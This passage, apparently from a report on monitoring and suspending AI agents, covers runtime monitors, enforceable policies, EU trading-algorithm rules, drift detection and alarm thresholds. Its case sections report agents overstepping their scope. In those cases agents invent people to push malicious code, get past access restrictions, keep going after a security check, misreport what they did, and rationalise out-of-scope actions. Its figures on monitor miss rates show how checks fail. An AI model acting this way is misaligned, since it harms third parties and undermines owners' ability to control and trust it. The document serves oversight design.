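Wang and colleagues also claim that messages arriving out of order can cause MI9 to miss violations but never to report a false one, so it will never halt legitimate work by mistake. This is doubtful for a rule with a deadline. If the manager approves after 55 seconds and a network fault delays the message by another ten, the machine will time out and report a violation that didn't happen. A harness can reduce the problem by using the time of the approval and allowing a short grace period. MI9 also keeps a separate machine for each agent,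 so two agents that split a forbidden sequence between them could escape a rule written for one. To catch them, MI9 has to track which agent delegated work to which.

The published test is weak evidence of how MI9 would perform on real agents. Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,033 scenarios, 362 of which contained no attack. A larger Gemini model produced the monitoring logs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them. In this synthetic test, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing monitoring tools.

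For a suspension rule, the share of violations the system stops in time matters more. MI9 stopped 57.8% of attempts before they were complete, while the other two stopped 11.6% and 2.0%. So even in its developers' own simulation, about two in five attempts went through. Wang and colleagues calculate the reported false positive rate of 0.0121% by dividing false alarms by the number of detections, so it doesn't measure how often the system would interrupt legitimate work, which an owner needs to know.

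### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program and halt it. Such a monitor has a record of the program's steps so far. It has no information about what the program will do next, or about what it would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a policy only if every breach shows at a definite point in the run and nothing that happens afterwards can repair it. More formally, for every run σ that breaks the policy, there must be a number *i* such that:

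every run that begins with the first *i* steps of σ breaks the policy

Computer scientists call a policy of this kind a safety property. The advertising agent's daily ceiling and the ban on using labelled health data are both examples. If the agent commits more than $2,000 in a day, a specific purchase must have taken it over the limit, and no later purchase can change that.

"Treat customers fairly" fails the test, even if the retailer has settled what fairness means. Suppose it means that two customers who differ only in ethnic background should get the same offer. A record of what the agent offered one customer doesn't show what it would have offered the other. Schneider makes this argument about information flow, where an observer can tell whether a program's output reveals a secret only by comparing it with the output the program would give for other possible secrets.

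The retailer can replace such a policy with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce, such as "never use a customer's postcode to set an offer", since postcodes often reveal ethnic background. But that rule would also block a harmless offer for people who live near a new shop. The retailer could instead set a statistical limit, so that the harness suspends the agent if, at any time after the first 1,000 offers, the average discounts for two groups differ by more than five percentage points. A breach of this limit happens at a definite moment, but the limit measures only one aspect of fairness.

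"Finish the task eventually" fails for a different reason. However long the agent has been working, it might still finish, so the monitor can never determine that it has broken the rule. "Finish within 200 steps" is enforceable because the monitor can halt the agent before step 201. With "Finish within two hours", the monitor can detect a missed deadline but can't prevent it, because halting the agent doesn't stop the clock.

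Halting an agent can even cause a breach. In Schneider's example of an online sale, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it. If the advertising agent has taken a deposit from a supplier for a joint campaign and the harness then suspends it, the supplier may never get the campaign. A person has to take over obligations like this.

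A policy that is a safety property is enforceable only if the monitor receives every relevant action and can stop it, and the program cannot alter the monitor. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine the result by separating actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. The harness can refuse the agent's bid, but it can only observe the passage of time or a charge the advertising platform has already made. If such an event can break a policy by itself, the harness can at best respond afterwards.

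Schneider's result also means that monitors of this kind can run side by side and together enforce all their policies. The legal department can write the rule on health data, and the finance department can write the rule on campaign approvals. The harness can then refuse any action that either rule forbids.

### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can also delay actions. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), analyse monitors that suppress a program's actions and insert them again later. The program carries on as if its actions had taken effect, while the monitor keeps them in a queue. The monitor releases them once the whole series complies with the policy.

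One of their policies is that a program that does anything must eventually carry out an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce this, because a program that hasn't yet done its audit may still do it. A monitor with a queue can hold the program's actions until the audit takes place, so if the audit never happens, none of them takes effect. Similarly, the retailer's harness could hold the audience, budget and text of a new campaign, and send them to the advertising platform only after the agent has recorded a legal check.

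This doesn't work for actions that need an answer from outside. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. An agent in a live auction likewise learns whether it won only by bidding, so the harness has to decide whether to allow the bid before it goes out.

Even with a queue, the harness cannot enforce some policies, such as requiring a program to eventually stop or to eventually close everything it opens. If the agent runs one campaign at a time, the harness could in principle hold back each campaign's actions until they include the one that closes it. But if campaigns overlap, they may never all be closed at the same time, so the harness might never be able to release the queue. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) applies this theory to AI agents that use tools, with a gate that has limited memory.

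### What the tests found

Wen and colleagues tested Arbiter-K on recordings of successful attacks on agents. They replayed each case up to the dangerous step and checked whether Arbiter-K blocked it, then did the same with harmless steps. Most of these tests ran on OpenClaw, an agent framework with some safety rules of its own. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate test of auto mode on 128 scenarios, which varied in how much an action would affect and how risky the setting was.

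| Check | Source | Dangerous actions stopped | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own rules | Wen and colleagues | 118 of 1,914 (6%) | 22 of 312 (7%) |
| OpenClaw with Arbiter-K | Wen and colleagues | 1,779 of 1,914 (93%) | 35 of 312 (11%) |
| Claude Code auto mode | Anthropic, via gu-log | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Claude Code auto mode | BestHub | 27 of 142 (19%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

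Arbiter-K's 93% is a large improvement, but each replay ends at the dangerous step, so the agent cannot try another route after a block. The additional false blocks fell mainly on delegating work, changing calendars and communicating with outsiders. An advertising agent deals with outsiders all day, so it might do worse than 11%. For NanoBot, a smaller framework, Wen and colleagues report 2 false blocks in 194 cases in one place, but percentages elsewhere in the paper imply about 11 false blocks.

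When tested alone, rules that examine one action at a time caught 93.0% of the unsafe cases. Adding OpenClaw's own rules to Arbiter-K's blocked more legitimate work without catching any more unsafe cases. A company that adds a new rule after every incident may get the same result.

Anthropic's figures for auto mode show that reducing false blocks came with missing more overeager actions. The first stage, used alone, wrongly blocked 8.5% of real calls and missed 6.6% of overeager actions. The full system reduced false blocks to 0.4% but missed 17% of overeager actions, or about nine of 52. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic's warning that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

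The much worse result at BestHub comes from a second-hand account and scenarios built to test excessive privileges, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's result. But it suggests that a classifier's results on one kind of work may not hold for another, so the retailer would have to test any classifier on its own agent's requests.

Checks before an action also can't catch problems that arise during it. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 simulated trials with agents that control robots. Their system intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and rival systems that also checked actions in advance did equally well. The systems that only checked in advance never detected changes in conditions during an action. Qin and colleagues' monitor detected 61.3% of these changes, but unsafe actions still continued in 22.2% of cases.

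All these tests used recordings, simulations or programming work. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to August 2026 on agents that run computer networks and cloud services. It found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change live systems, for which suspension rules matter most.

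### When to block and when to suspend

For most breaches, a block with an explanation is enough. Wen and colleagues argue against ending a whole session over one violation, because the agent then has to repeat its earlier work. In their tests, a message of about 250 to 300 tokens could explain the block and let the agent keep about 90% of its work. Their objection doesn't apply to a suspension, which preserves the work. The waste they measured, at least 1,400 tokens per failed attempt, would also cost less than a cent at the $5 price used earlier. The larger drawbacks of a suspension are the hours the agent sits idle and the time a person spends reviewing it.

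A single attempt can justify suspension if it is severe enough. MI9 has four levels of response: closer monitoring, a ban on new plans, the removal of tools, and isolation, where the agent keeps running but receives only simulated replies from its tools. In a sample policy for an investment bank, Wang and colleagues restrict a trading agent if it touches an unauthorised financial instrument and isolate it if its position exceeds 150% of the limit. They also consider how much money is at risk and whether the damage can be reversed. For the retailer, one request for an audience of diabetes customers warrants a block, but an attempt to send the entire customer database to an unknown website warrants immediate suspension, even if the harness has blocked it.

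Repeated denials are harder to interpret. An agent that makes the same forbidden request ten times is probably stuck in a loop, which a step limit would also catch. But if an agent asks for the diabetes column, then copies the customer numbers into a plain list, and then looks for the same people in customer complaint records, it is working around the rule. The sample rule therefore counts different attempts. Software can compare the tools and data in each request, but it may take a model or a person to recognise that three requests have the same purpose.

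An agent should be suspended at the first sign of tampering, such as an attempt to edit a rule, remove a label, switch off the logs or use another agent's credentials. Every other check depends on the agent being unable to alter the monitor, so after such an attempt the owner can no longer assume that the remaining checks work. Some attempts will be innocent. For example, an agent may delete logs because the disk is full, and a reviewer can resolve such a case quickly.

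A blocked attempt shows that the agent, with its present instructions and data, will request something the policy forbids, and its next request may be one that no rule covers. That is a reason to suspend the agent, even though the block prevented any harm and the retailer loses a day's advertising. Qin and colleagues draw on research that distinguishes preventing a violation from penalising it afterwards, and an owner may see suspension after a successful block as a pointless penalty.

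The checks also miss some dangerous actions. If a classifier misses 17% of them and attempts are independent, an agent that makes four attempts has about a 53% chance (1 − 0.83⁴) of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that catches one version of a request will often catch the next. Even so, an agent that can keep trying is more likely to get one through, and only suspending it stops the attempts.

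A first breach is weak evidence for suspension if the agent had no way of knowing about the rule. The case is much stronger if the agent tries again by another route after the harness has returned an explanation of the ban. The rule itself may also be at fault. If several unrelated agents trigger the same rule on the same day, somebody should check whether a label or a limit has changed before suspending all of them.

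## Authorised strategies: detecting an agent that has left its approved course

Most guardrails apply to one action or a short series of actions, but an authorised strategy covers the whole course of an agent's work. This makes it the hardest of the three triggers to define. The owner has to decide what the agent was approved to do before software can detect a departure.

### When every action is permitted

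If the advertising agent starts buying video advertisements, the harness can detect this from the type of advertisement. Suppose instead that the agent buys only search advertisements for the three approved products, one of which is a coffee machine. In its first month, it spends 60% of its money on general searches such as "quiet coffee machine", 35% on searches for the retailer's own name and 5% on searches for rivals' names. People who search for rivals are cheap to win over, so the agent shifts a little more money to those searches each week. Fourteen weeks later, it spends 75% on rivals' names, 15% on general searches and 10% on the retailer's own name.

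Each bid is small, advertises an approved product and uses no health data. The agent never spends more than $1,800 a day, and sales go up. But the retailer is now running a campaign against its competitors that no manager chose. The competitors may start bidding on the retailer's name in return, which would make it more expensive for the retailer to reach its own customers, or they may complain about the use of their trademarks. The marketing manager might have accepted these risks if someone had asked her.

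A guardrail against rivals' names would have prevented this if somebody had thought of it, and in hindsight most strategy violations could have been prevented in the same way. The trigger is needed for courses of action that the owner did not foresee. To detect these, the harness has to compare a pattern of behaviour with an intention that the manager may never have written down.

### What an authorisation contains

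In April 2026, the company Andon Labs gave an AI agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and a bank account with $100,000, and told it to make a profit. The agent opened the shop, bought stock and hired staff. A faulty form also led it to try to hire a painter in Afghanistan, and it failed to schedule anyone to work on the opening day. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sells advice on governing agents, complains that the agent had no governance document and no person answerable for it. The agent had an aim but no authorised strategy, so nobody could say in advance whether it was allowed to hire staff, and a human approved the hiring afterwards.

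Daniel Popovski, in *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, wants boards and executives to approve a statement of authority for each agent. It would cover the decisions the agent may make, its thresholds, when it must escalate a matter and the areas reserved for people. Without one, Popovski argues, an organisation can't show that an action fell within the agent's scope.

The *Agent Action Authorization Matrix (AAM)*, a published template for agents built with Microsoft's tools, is much more detailed. The owner describes the agent's purpose in one paragraph and lists what is out of scope. The template lists each permitted action with the system it affects, the conditions for taking it and the evidence to log, and each prohibited action with the mechanism that blocks it. It also has fields for limits on money, speed and working hours, and for approval by both a compliance or risk officer and the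 platform owner. Before the agent goes live, its owner must attempt prohibited actions and confirm that the system blocks and logs them.

The template has some gaps that matter for a suspension rule. It lists "scope drift" as a reason to call in a human, but doesn't define it. It has a date for the next review, but nothing stops the agent if that date passes without one. It requires formal change management for any change to the permitted or prohibited actions, but doesn't mention replacing the model, which could change the agent's behaviour while both lists stay the same.

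After the episode with rivals' names, the retailer could write an authorisation like this:

| Part | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Aim | Sell more of three named products, at no more than $25 of advertising per sale |
| Permitted means | Search advertisements on general product terms and on the retailer's own name |
| Excluded means | Rivals' brand names, customers' health data |
| Limits | $2,000 a day in total, $300 a day on any one search term |
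| Expiry | 31 December, when the harness suspends the agent unless the manager has renewed the approval |
| Changes that need fresh approval | A new model, tool, product, country or type of search term, and any change to the limits |

The last row also covers actions on neither list. A new type of search term needs approval, so the agent has to ask before using one. If the agent could use any term that the retailer had not excluded, the list of excluded means would have to be complete, and the retailer has already found it incomplete once.

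### Actual and apparent authority

The authorisation limits the agent, but the retailer may still be bound by a deal that exceeds it. The law of agency distinguishes an agent's actual authority, which is what its principal (the person or company it acts for) has permitted it to do, from its apparent authority, which is what an outsider may reasonably believe it is permitted to do. A deal outside the agent's actual authority can bind the company if it falls within the agent's apparent authority.

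Suppose the advertising agent writes to a website owner and agrees to a three-month package for $9,000. This is outside its actual authority, since it may buy only search advertisements. But if the retailer lets it sign e-mails as "Head of Advertising", the website owner could reasonably think it has the authority to agree to the package. Suspending the agent would stop it from making more deals, but it would not release the retailer from this one.

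Thoughtworks therefore treats an agent's title, and any notice that its offers need human confirmation, as legal decisions. An agent called "Junior Clerk" has less apparent authority than one called "VP of Procurement", even if both have the same technical limits. Thoughtworks claims that apparent authority applies to AI agents exactly as it does to people. This claim goes further than its evidence, because it cites no court ruling on an AI agent and the law differs between countries. But an owner loses little by assuming it's right. The retailer can give the agent a modest title and tell suppliers that only the marketing manager can agree to anything other than a search bid.

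### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

Financial firms in the EU have needed formal approval for automated strategies since January 2018, when the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 began to apply. Under Article 5, senior management must designate a person to authorise each new trading system, algorithm or strategy that leads to the execution of orders, and any substantial update to one. The firm must record every material change to the software, including who made it and who approved it.

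The firm must first test the algorithm, using methods that ensure it behaves as intended, complies with the firm's legal duties and the trading venue's rules, and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also keep working in stressed markets, and the firm must be able to switch it off where necessary. Article 7 requires the firm to do most of this testing in an environment separate from live trading, and Article 6 requires it to test how the algorithm interacts with the venue's systems. Before deployment, the firm must also set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses (Article 8).

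Article 12 of the regulation requires "kill functionality", meaning that a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order. The retailer could likewise withdraw its agent's pending bids, but not the advertisements people have already clicked on.

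Article 15 contains the closest precedent for an automatic suspension. The firm must count how many times a strategy has been applied, and after a set number of repetitions the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff re-enables it. That rule has all five parts, whereas the American Market Access Rule requires only blocks. Article 15 also shows that a crude strategy trigger can still be useful, since it counts repetitions regardless of whether the strategy is sensible.

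Yet the regulation does not define a strategy. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, offers a definition in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It defines a strategy as a set of decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective. Each strategy must produce observable behaviour, and supervisors must be able to test it and tell it apart from others. ESMA found that some interpretations are too broad, treating many instruments and venues as one strategy, while others are so narrow that a firm could claim to have thousands. The retailer must also decide how broadly to define a strategy. It could treat "search advertising" as one strategy, which would include bidding on rivals' names, or treat every search term as its own strategy, which would leave the manager with hundreds to approve.

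Formal rules also don't guarantee good practice. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, reviewed how ten trading firms complied with the UK version of these standards. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, most of the firms understood their obligations well, but the FCA found shortcomings in governance, testing and deployment.

The EU's approach is hard to copy mainly because it depends on somebody making a change. When a trading firm installs new code, the installation prompts tests and a signature. The advertising agent's model, code and credentials were the same when it moved its budget to rivals' names, so there was no update to authorise. ESMA describes a related problem with algorithms that firms recalibrate often, where many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The owner of an AI agent has to treat a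 large enough change in behaviour as an update, even if nobody has touched the software.

### Agents that exceeded their task in 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking challenges set in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

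The test conditions made this more likely. AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, but hadn't specifically told them not to use it for anything else or not to deceive people. Its authorisation therefore listed a permitted means without stating the purpose. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In a number of runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had all the instructions they needed.

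Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are not general failure rates, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI also cannot yet say how far the agents believed they were acting in a fictional test.

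Clearer instructions may not be enough to keep an agent within its scope. AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in full simulation, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, it carried on after AISI had explicitly told it that anything not listed was out of scope. In its reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged that an action was out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The harness therefore also has to enforce the list of permitted means.

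AISI returned to the July incident in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated replications, the model often concluded for invalid reasons that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. Questioning an agent about its limits before deployment is therefore a poor way for an owner to test whether it will keep to them.

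*Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that newer models did better in the replications, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising the test. If the models recognised the test, good results before deployment are weak evidence of how an agent will behave afterwards. AISI (2026) holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and the same principle makes sense for a live system.

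In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes continued without asking the user's permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. These accounts all draw on one Wall Street Journal report and give no figures, so it is unclear how often the model left its scope or how much this counted in the decision compared with the other problems.

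### Comparing actions with an approved plan

One way to detect a departure is to have the agent submit a plan for a person to approve, then compare its actions with the approved plan. The harness needs the plan, a log of the agent's actions and a way to assign each action to a part of the plan. The advertising agent might propose to spend 60% of next week's budget on general searches, 35% on searches for the retailer's name and 5% on experiments. The harness adds up the actual spending in each category and refers the matter to the manager if any category's share differs from the plan by more than ten percentage points.

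As with a daily ceiling, the totals matter more than the individual bids. ESMA likewise expects firms to check the running total when an algorithm splits a large order. The harness should also take its figures from its own log and the advertising platform, because a model that misreports its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in tests, could write a report that matches the plan.

The comparison works poorly if the plan is too loose or too detailed. A plan that allows "search terms relevant to coffee machines" also allows a rival's name. If the plan sets a price for every term, the agent will have to depart from it within hours because auction prices move. Assigning actions to headings can also go wrong. Some brand names are ordinary words, so a fixed rule may not recognise a search for a rival, and a model making the judgement will sometimes be wrong.

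A plan also gives little indication of an action's purpose. AISI's agents could have submitted a plan to "use the internet to obtain what the task requires", and much of what they then did would have matched it.

### Reviewing the whole sequence

A reviewer, usually a second model, can instead read everything the agent has done and judge what it is working towards. OpenAI built such a monitor after failures by a model designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two of these failures, both from limited internal use.

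In one of two cases that OpenAI describes, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them publicly. To do so, it spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access, a point at which earlier models had given up. In the other case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was meant to solve, and it kept trying after a security check stopped its first attempt. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

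OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions in long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added the monitor, which reads the whole sequence as it develops and can pause the session and alert the user. If the alarm is false, the user can let the work continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

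This is one of the few published accounts of a suspension and reinstatement from start to finish, but it is hard to judge how well the monitor works. OpenAI gives no detection or false alarm rate, though it concedes that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. The replays did not always reproduce the original misbehaviour. OpenAI also graded the misses itself and rated them all low in severity, though many owners would want to hear about two of them. In one, the model explored running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In the other, it issued a command to end every process it could on the machine it was using, and the command had no effect only because it timed out.

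A monitor that rereads the whole sequence after each action would add about another $200 to the 200-step run priced earlier. A review after every twentieth action would cost only about $11, but the agent could then take 19 actions before anyone notices a change of course. The monitor could keep a summary instead of rereading, but the summary might omit a detail that later matters.

The reviewer can also be misled. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning will see its justifications, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A reviewer that can't see the authorisation has to rely on a general sense of what is acceptable. Many companies bid on their rivals' names, so a general-purpose monitor would probably find nothing wrong with the advertising agent doing the same.

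### Measuring drift from past behaviour

Drift detection needs no plan and no judgement about purpose. The harness records how the agent behaved during a period that its owner was happy with, then measures how far its present behaviour differs. For spending divided into categories, a simple measure is:

drift = ½ × the sum, over all categories, of |share in the reference period − share now|

The result is 0 if nothing has changed and 100% if the agent has moved all its money to categories it did not use before. For the advertising agent, the shares have changed by 45, 25 and 70 percentage points. Half of the sum is 70, so 70% of the budget has moved.

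Whether the harness detects the drift depends on the reference period. The share of rivals' names rose by five percentage points a week, so if the harness compares each week with the one before and raises an alarm above 10%, it will never raise one. If it compares each week with the first month, it will raise the alarm in the third week, when drift reaches 15%. The harness should therefore keep a fixed reference and replace it only when a person approves the new behaviour.

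The choice of categories matters just as much. If the harness divides spending only into search and video, the measured drift stays at zero, because the agent never stopped buying search advertisements. An owner has to guess which features of the agent's behaviour might change, though this is easier than listing every forbidden strategy. Tracking several features, such as the hour of the day, the tools used and the companies the agent contacts, makes a change less likely to go undetected but a false alarm more likely.

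Drift also has innocent causes. If an agent divides its money equally among three products and one sells out, moving that product's share equally to the other two produces a drift of 33%. On a day with only four bids of equal size, one unusual bid produces a drift of 25%. A high value is therefore a good reason for a person to review the agent's activity, but by itself it is weak evidence of a violation. Nor does a low value rule out a violation, because an agent that has pursued an unapproved strategy since its first day will show no drift.

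Thoughtworks proposes a scheduled "drift review", in which engineers and lawyers try to provoke the agent into exceeding its original authority. The review can find problems that have not yet appeared in the log. For example, the retailer could give the agent a simulated advertising account in which rivals' names are unusually cheap, to see whether it bids on them without asking.

### Forbidden strategies and better ones

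All three methods can also flag a good idea. Suppose the agent finds that people who search for descaling liquid often go on to buy a new coffee machine, and nobody at the retailer had thought of advertising to them. "Descaling liquid" is a new type of search term, so the agent isn't authorised to use it, but the manager would probably welcome the idea.

The authorisation can separate the two cases if it lists excluded means as well as approved ones. The manager has already considered bidding on rivals' names and decided against it, so the harness should block those bids however profitable they look. Searches for descaling liquid are on neither list, so the harness should hold those bids and pass the proposal to the manager while the agent carries on with its approved work.

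A good result doesn't show that an agent acted within its authority. The training method that OpenAI's model published against instructions was a real improvement, and six later record-setting entries in the contest cited it. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. At a company with trade secrets to protect, the same act could have caused serious losses.

An owner could adapt the EU trading rules' procedure for exceptions. Under Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. The marketing manager could similarly allow the agent to spend $50 a day on searches for descaling liquid for one week, then decide whether to add those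 searches to the authorisation.

An agent that stops to ask about every small novelty is not much use, though. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within its limits, and that Jain told the Wall Street Journal that balancing the two remains difficult. The retailer can reduce the number of questions by approving a small, separately capped budget for experiments in advance, with the excluded means still prohibited. At $50 a day, the agent could try the descaling searches without asking and would need approval only to expand them.

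As with a guardrail, the case for suspension depends largely on what the agent does after a refusal. It is strong if the agent pursues the same strategy under another name or leaves it out of its reports. In the original episode, the agent had hidden nothing and nobody had ruled out bids on rivals' names. The harness could have held those bids until the manager decided. If she had approved them, somebody would have had to update the plan and the reference period, or the same alarm would have gone off again the next day.

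## From an alarm to a suspension: thresholds, false alarms and human review

The three triggers vary widely in how reliably their alarms show a violation. The harness can calculate whether the advertising agent's next bid would take it over $2,000. But when the agent's spending has drifted by 15%, or a classifier flags an audience that may draw on health data, the alarm is only evidence of a violation. The owner has to decide in advance how strong the evidence must be before the harness suspends the agent, and whether a person should check it first.

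### Why most alarms are false

Violations are rare, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector monitors 10,000 daily runs of agents like the retailer's, and 10 of these runs contain a violation. The detector catches 9 of them. It also raises an alarm in 1% of the other 9,990 runs, which adds about 100 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is:

9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8%, or about 1 in 12

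A supplier could truthfully advertise this detector as catching 90% of violations with a false alarm rate of 1%. Those two figures aren't enough to work out how likely an alarm is to be real, because that also depends on how common violations are. If 100 of the 10,000 runs contained a violation, the same detector would raise 90 real alarms and 99 false ones, so nearly half would be real. An alarm about an agent with a history of violations is therefore more likely to be real than the same alarm about an agent with a clean record.

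### The break-even point

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a suspension. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *C* the cost of a needless stop and *H* the harm that a stop prevents, after subtracting any cost of the stop itself. If the harness suspends the agent, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it lets the agent run, the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Suspending is cheaper when:

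*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

This rearranges to:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If a false alarm keeps the advertising agent idle until the next morning, the retailer might lose $200 in profit and staff time. If a justified stop prevents $9,800 of harm on average, suspending the agent breaks even when the chance of a violation is 200 ÷ (200 + 9,800), or 2%. The chance after an alarm is 8%, so the harness should suspend the agent on every alarm, even though 11 in 12 of the stops will be needless. Over the 10,000 runs, the needless stops cost $20,000 and the justified ones prevent $88,200 of harm. The detector could raise 441 false alarms for its 9 real ones before the suspensions cost more than they saved.

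The weak point of the calculation is *H*, because the retailer can work out the cost of a needless stop from its sales records but has to guess the harm from a kind of violation it may never have experienced. If the harm is really $1,000, the break-even point rises to about 17%, and the same alarms no longer justify a stop. Owners may also forget part of the harm, such as the cost of finding out what happened. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimate OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing just to investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

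### Suspending first or calling a person first

A person who checks each alarm before the agent is suspended can prevent most needless stops, but the agent keeps running during the check. The harness could instead suspend the agent first and let the person check while it is idle. If the person reaches the same verdict either way, the two rules differ only in what happens during the check. The break-even formula still applies, but *C* becomes the loss from stopping the agent for the length of the check, and *H* the harm a violation would do in that time.

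Suppose the marketing manager needs half an hour to check an alarm, and half an hour without the agent costs the retailer $10. If the alarm concerns a slow drift towards rivals' brand names, the agent might do another $30 of harm while she checks. The break-even point is 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25%, so an alarm with an 8% chance of being real should go to the manager first. If the alarm concerns an upload of the customer database, the agent could do all $9,800 of the harm before she reads the message. The break-even point is then about 0.1%, so the harness should suspend the agent at once.

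So the speed of the harm matters more than its eventual size. The agent that got stuck on a ledger was spending about $833 a minute, so letting it run during a half-hour check would have cost its owners about $25,000. After the July attack, OpenAI concluded that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

Suspending first is also more attractive if a false alarm is easy to reverse. With the monitor that OpenAI built for long sessions, the user can simply resume the work. For developers who use OpenAI's models through its API, however, OpenAI's documentation page *misalignment monitoring* states that there is no general way to resume a conversation the monitor has stopped. A false alarm near the end of the retailer's $3.90 market analysis could therefore mean losing all of it, unless the harness had saved the work elsewhere.

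The monitor for developers also runs alongside the agent without delaying each action, so an action may be complete before the monitor reacts. The documentation warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. It tells developers to send no further actions for that conversation, not to retry the blocked work automatically, and to have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

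### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's August 2026 procedure, described earlier, alerts staff before any activity is paused but limits their time to review the alert. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a critical alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The automated investigators that raise these alerts look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

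Requiring proof amounts to setting a very low break-even point. That makes sense for models that can attack other companies' computers, because an attack may do thousands of times as much harm as interrupting an experiment.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't said what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders can't work out the total cost.

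The retailer's agent may spend $20 a day on model calls, and 20% of that would be $4, or $40,000 over 10,000 runs. With the $20,000 for needless stops, the detector would cost $60,000 and prevent $88,200 of harm. If only 5 runs in 10,000 contained a violation, it would prevent about $44,100 of harm and the monitoring would lose money, even though suspending on each alarm would still be right.

On 29 October, OpenAI published a fuller description of the system, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises. It has four layers:

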